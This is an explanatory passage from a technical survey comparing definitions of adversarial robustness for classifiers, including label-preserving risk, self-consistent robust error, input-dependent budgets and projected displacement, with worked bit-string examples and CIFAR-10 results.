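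Gourdeau and colleagues still prefer ER. In their view, an adversary's power should come from creating inputs on which the classifier and the true rule differ.

### Perturbations that preserve the label

Suggala and colleagues keep the comparison with the original label but ignore every perturbation that changes the true label. They define the true label by a reference classifier, which for photographs is human vision. With c as the reference, an input x counts as an adversarial failure if

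h(x) = c(x), and some x′ in B_r(x) has c(x′) = c(x) and h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

Inputs that h misclassifies from the start do not count, so a classifier that is always wrong has an adversarial risk of zero. The standard risk has to be added to correct this. The sum is the probability that the ball contains a point, possibly x itself, that has the same true label as x and that h misclassifies. Any such point is a failure under both CI and ER, so the sum is never higher than either of them.

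These are the values for the earlier four-bit example, in which the true rule is x1 AND x2 and the adversary can flip one bit:

| Classifier | Standard risk | Adversarial part | Sum | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND of all four bits | 3/16 | 1/16 | 4/16 | 10/16 |
| Constant 0 | 4/16 | 0 | 4/16 | 12/16 |

The 1/16 comes from the string 1111. The four-bit AND labels it correctly, but flipping the third or fourth bit changes the prediction to 0 while the true label stays 1.

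The true rule now ranks first, whereas it ranks last under CI and PC. The other two classifiers tie, as would any AND of the two true bits and some extra ones. If the true label is 1, such a classifier is either already wrong or becomes wrong when the adversary flips an extra bit to 0. If the true label is 0, it always returns 0, so it makes no error. The sum therefore doesn't detect over-robustness. For the 100-bit AND that FIND-S learned from a 20-bit true rule, the sum is about one in a million at a budget of ten flips, while ER is 59%.

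Suggala and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes which classifiers one would get by minimising

standard risk + λ · adversarial part

for any λ of at least zero. If the reference is a Bayes rule, then every minimiser is as accurate as that rule. The proof is short. The Bayes rule has the lowest possible standard risk and an adversarial part of zero. No classifier can do better on either term, so any classifier with the same total must also have the lowest possible standard risk. In the earlier two-point example, minimising CI selected "always minus". Under the new objective, the truth scores 0 and "always minus" scores 0.1.

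The theorem also covers the logistic loss, which is smooth and practical for training, provided that the label probabilities stay at least some fixed distance from 1/2.

However, the theorem doesn't imply that accurate classifiers are robust. Suppose a linear reference classifier uses a few relevant features and is right on 99.9% of inputs. A second classifier uses the same features but adds a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 for each of 10,000 pure noise features with a variance of 1. Its accuracy is still about 99.8%. But if an adversary moves every noise feature by 0.18 in the harmful direction, the second classifier reverses its answer on more than 99% of inputs, while the reference classifier's answers don't change. Suggala and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which a classifier within two percentage points of the best accuracy has an adversarial risk of at least 95%. The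 revised definition therefore still counts the failures that first made researchers worry about adversarial examples.

The definition's main weakness is that it depends on the reference. If the reference is not a Bayes rule, Theorem 1 no longer applies. For example, the training labels might come from biopsies while the reference is a doctor who looks only at scans. Raising λ then moves the minimiser away from the most accurate classifier and towards the doctor's judgements.

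There may also be several Bayes rules. Suppose some features are always zero in the data. A linear classifier starts with random weights on these features, and training never changes them because they have no effect on the classifier's output on the data. Suggala and colleagues prove that gradient descent then typically finds a rule that is as accurate as any other but has an adversarial risk of at least 95%, measured against a reference that ignores those features. If the learned rule were the reference, its adversarial risk would be zero. The data are compatible with both references, as in the two-bit example.

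In practice, Suggala and colleagues suggest either querying the reference directly or replacing it with a surrogate, such as a network trained on a large amount of related data. But a perturbation can wrongly change the surrogate's label as well as the classifier's, in which case the definition treats it as a real change of class and doesn't count it. RobustBench doesn't use a reference classifier.

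### Self-consistent robust error

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem that can arise even when no true label changes. Suppose an image x is a cat with probability 90%, and a slightly altered, blurrier version x′ is a cat with probability 60%. The most probable label is "cat" for both, so CI and ER agree. But networks output probabilities, and the usual robust training objective pushes the network to output 90% for x′ instead of 60%.

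Let p(x) be the true label probabilities at x and q(x) the network's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are equal. The usual objective is

E[max over x′ in B_r(x) of KL(p(x) ‖ q(x′))]

Pang and colleagues replace p(x) with p(x′) and call the result the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

E[max over x′ in B_r(x) of KL(p(x′) ‖ q(x′))]

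A network that outputs the true probabilities has a SCORE of zero for any set of allowed changes, because every term compares p(x′) with itself. The usual objective penalises the same network wherever the true probabilities vary within the ball. In the cat example, the usual penalty is 0.23 at x′ for outputting the true probabilities and zero for outputting 90% for both images. Under SCORE, the penalty is zero for the true probabilities and 0.31 for the constant 90%.

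SCORE is a version of ER for probabilities, so in principle it removes the penalty on a perfect classifier and penalises an over-robust one. It requires even more information than ER, because the true label probabilities must be known throughout each ball, along with how they change from point to point. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate these changes from data, but the estimates were too variable to train on.

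They therefore looked for a bound that they could calculate. If one replaces the KL divergence with a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, then

|U − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ U + C

Here U is the usual objective, measured with the new distance. C is the average over x of the largest distance between the true probabilities at x and those at any point in its ball. C doesn't depend on the network.

The earlier bounds on CI and ER are the special case where the distance between two labels is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. In that case, U is CI, SCORE is ER and C is the truth-change probability T_r.

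Since C is fixed, reducing U reduces the upper bound on SCORE. Pang and colleagues therefore still train the network to match the original label throughout the ball, and change only how they measure the mismatch. But the lower bound means that once U falls below C, reducing it further forces SCORE up. In a one-dimensional example with known probabilities, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when U fell to roughly that value. Pang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why robust training often overfits and why stopping early helps, though they do not claim to have shown this conclusively.

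Plain distances worked poorly as training losses, so they used the squared error, for which they prove a related bound. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack:

| Network and data | Loss | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no extra images | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| ResNet-18, no extra images | Squared error | 83.75% | 49.57% |
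| WRN-28-10, 1 million generated images | KL | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| WRN-28-10, 1 million generated images | Squared error | 88.10% | 61.51% |
| WRN-70-16, 1 million generated images | KL | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| WRN-70-16, 1 million generated images | Squared error | 88.57% | 63.74% |

Ordinary accuracy rose by about two points and robust accuracy by less than one. This fits the idea that the usual objective makes networks too smooth, but it is weak evidence for the new definition because the squared-error networks also differed in other training settings, such as the learning rate or the batch size, and none of them was trained on SCORE itself.

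The robust accuracies were high for 2022 but not the highest. Pang and colleagues list a 2021 network with 66.10% that used 100 million generated images. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* reports that by early 2025, progress on RobustBench had levelled off well short of perfect robustness.

Pang and colleagues evaluate their SCORE networks in the usual way, without a new benchmark. They assume that the most probable label stays the same throughout the ball, under which CI and ER are equal. SCORE therefore addresses a problem in training but doesn't resolve the odd cases that arise when CI is used as an evaluation measure.

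### Budgets that depend on the input

Another approach is to keep the requirement of a constant prediction but apply it only as far as the true label stays constant around each input. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, show why no single budget may suit a whole dataset. Their example has four equally common points in the plane, and the label depends on the height:

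- On the left, one point at height 0.9 has label 0 and one at height 1.1 has label 1.
- On the right, one point at height 0.9 has label 0 and one at height 2 has label 1.

With a budget of 0.1, a horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal, even though it passes within 0.1 of the lower point on the right. A boundary halfway between the two points on the right would leave a distance of 0.55, but this budget doesn't reward the extra distance. A budget of 0.5 does force a classifier to use the wider gap on the right, but it also penalises accuracy, because no classifier can then be safe at both points on the left, and CI is at least 1/4.

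They also show that, for a fixed budget, if T_r is at most ε and a Bayes rule is the truth, the classifier with the lowest CI has a standard risk within ε of the minimum. For some distributions, however, any budget above this limit makes the classifier with the lowest CI disagree with the Bayes rule on half of all inputs.

One alternative, adaptive risk, assigns each input the largest ball around it on which a chosen Bayes rule is constant. A classifier fails at an input if it mislabels the input or changes its prediction anywhere in that ball. The chosen rule never fails because of a perturbation, so its adaptive risk equals its standard risk.

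A Bayes rule is determined only where data can occur, so Chowdhury and Urner give every other point the label of the nearest class. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently make the same choice, but they replace the ball around x with the region of points closer to x than to any possible input with a different label. If the only possible inputs are at 0 and 3 on a line, with different labels, the region around 0 ends at 1.5 on the right and has no limit on the left.

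Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that the nearest-class rule is right throughout these regions as often as the best possible classifier is right on unchanged inputs, so the requirement doesn't reduce accuracy. They also prove that no classifier with this accuracy can be robust on regions that are larger around every input, though another classifier can have larger regions around some inputs.

The regions resolve the two-bit example because the string 01 is equally far from 00 and 11 and so belongs to neither region. The classifier may give it any label, so both copying rules have a risk of zero. But when three bits always agree, the nearest-class rule is the majority vote, which can differ from the true rule. In the next table, 000 and 111 are equally common, the true rule copies bit 1, and the first three risks use a budget of one flip. "Label-preserving" is the sum from Suggala and colleagues'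 definition, and "nearest-class" uses Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's regions.

| Classifier | CI | ER | Label-preserving | Nearest-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy bit 1 (the truth) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy bit 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the nearest-class regions, the true rule has a risk of 1, as it does under CI. The adaptive definitions avoid penalizing a perfect classifier only if the true label away from the data is that of the nearest class.

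The same assumption matters when one estimates the budget from a sample. Chowdhury and Urner measure the distance from each example to the nearest one with a different label and multiply it by a constant, such as 1/2. In the four-point example, this gives budgets of 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. With a constant of at most 1/2, the balls around examples with different labels never overlap.

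On real images, these budgets may be too large. Given the class distances that Yang and colleagues measured, every CIFAR-10 training image would get a budget of at least 27/255, although some images begin to resemble another class at 16/255. Every MNIST digit would get at least 0.37, although a change of 0.3 can change the label of some digits. A dataset contains only a few of the images that could exist, so the nearest example with a different label can be much farther away than the point where the label changes.

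Wrong labels cause the opposite error. The two identical SVHN images with different labels would both get a budget of zero.

Chowdhury and Urner also use the adaptive balls for training, replacing each example with random points from its ball and giving them the example's label. They prove that if the labels contain no noise, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point still approaches perfect accuracy as the sample grows. They argue in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022) that a suitable definition of robustness should not conflict with accuracy.

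Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri study the noisy case for classifiers that take a majority vote among the k nearest training points. For ordinary accuracy, k must grow with the number of examples n, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. For the classifier to be right throughout regions that approach the full nearest-class regions, k must grow faster than the logarithm of n, because the vote must be right at every point of a region at once. Setting k to the square root of n, which is 1,000 for a million examples, meets both conditions. Some histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and vote within each cell, approach the best accuracy but never become robust in this sense.

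Neither method has replaced the fixed budget in RobustBench, the main benchmark. In 2025, RobustBench still used one budget for every image in a given leaderboard, according to *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*.

### Budgets that depend on the direction

A separate radius for each input still treats noise and a change towards another class alike if they are the same size. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* proposes a measure called projected displacement, which also takes the direction into account. A direction u is unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. For each unsafe direction, let g(x, u) be the distance one can move before the label changes. The threat of a perturbation δ is then

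max over unsafe u of max(δ · u, 0) / g(x, u)

where δ · u is how far δ moves the input along u. Suppose the only unsafe direction is to the right, and the label changes after a distance of 2. Moving 1 to the right has a threat of 0.5, and moving 3 straight up has a threat of zero. Moving 3 up and 1 to the right also has a threat of 0.5, even though the total distance is greater than 3.

If the unsafe directions and distances are exact, a perturbation with a threat below 1 cannot change the true label. The true label function therefore never fails on these perturbations, and any other classifier that fails on one has mislabeled the changed input. The measure keeps CI's comparison with the original label and replaces only the ball, so it no longer penalizes a perfect classifier but still misses over-robustness. The paper notes that its robust accuracy measures stability rather than correctness.

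In practice, nobody knows all the unsafe directions, so the paper estimates them from the training set, using 50 representative images from each class. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this gives 49,950 directions for each image. The paper assumes that the label changes halfway to each representative image. This is the same assumption as a constant of 1/2 in Chowdhury and Urner's method, so it can fail in the same way. For example, a few added pixels might turn a 1 into a 4 long before the image is halfway to any 4 in the training set.

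To test the measure, the researchers applied 150 common corruptions, including noise, blur and fog at several strengths, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and treated them all as harmless. For harmful changes, they used the differences between photographs of different classes. No limit on the largest pixel change could exclude the harmful changes without excluding several harmless ones. A limit on projected displacement could separate the two groups in most cases, as could a limit on DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity based on large vision models and human judgements. But attacks can fool learned measures like DreamSim, which also needs far more preparation.

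The harmful changes in this test were easy to recognise because each replaced one whole photograph with another. An adversary would look for the smallest change that alters the class, and the experiment does not show whether the measure would exclude such a change. Testing that would require human raters, as in the MNIST study.

Projected displacement is easier to combine with existing attacks than DreamSim is. Its set of permitted perturbations has flat sides and no dents, so an attack can quickly move a point that has left the set back into it. The researchers adapted AutoAttack to use projected displacement and ran it on networks from RobustBench. The RobustBench leaderboard continued to rank networks by attacks with a fixed limit on the size of the change.
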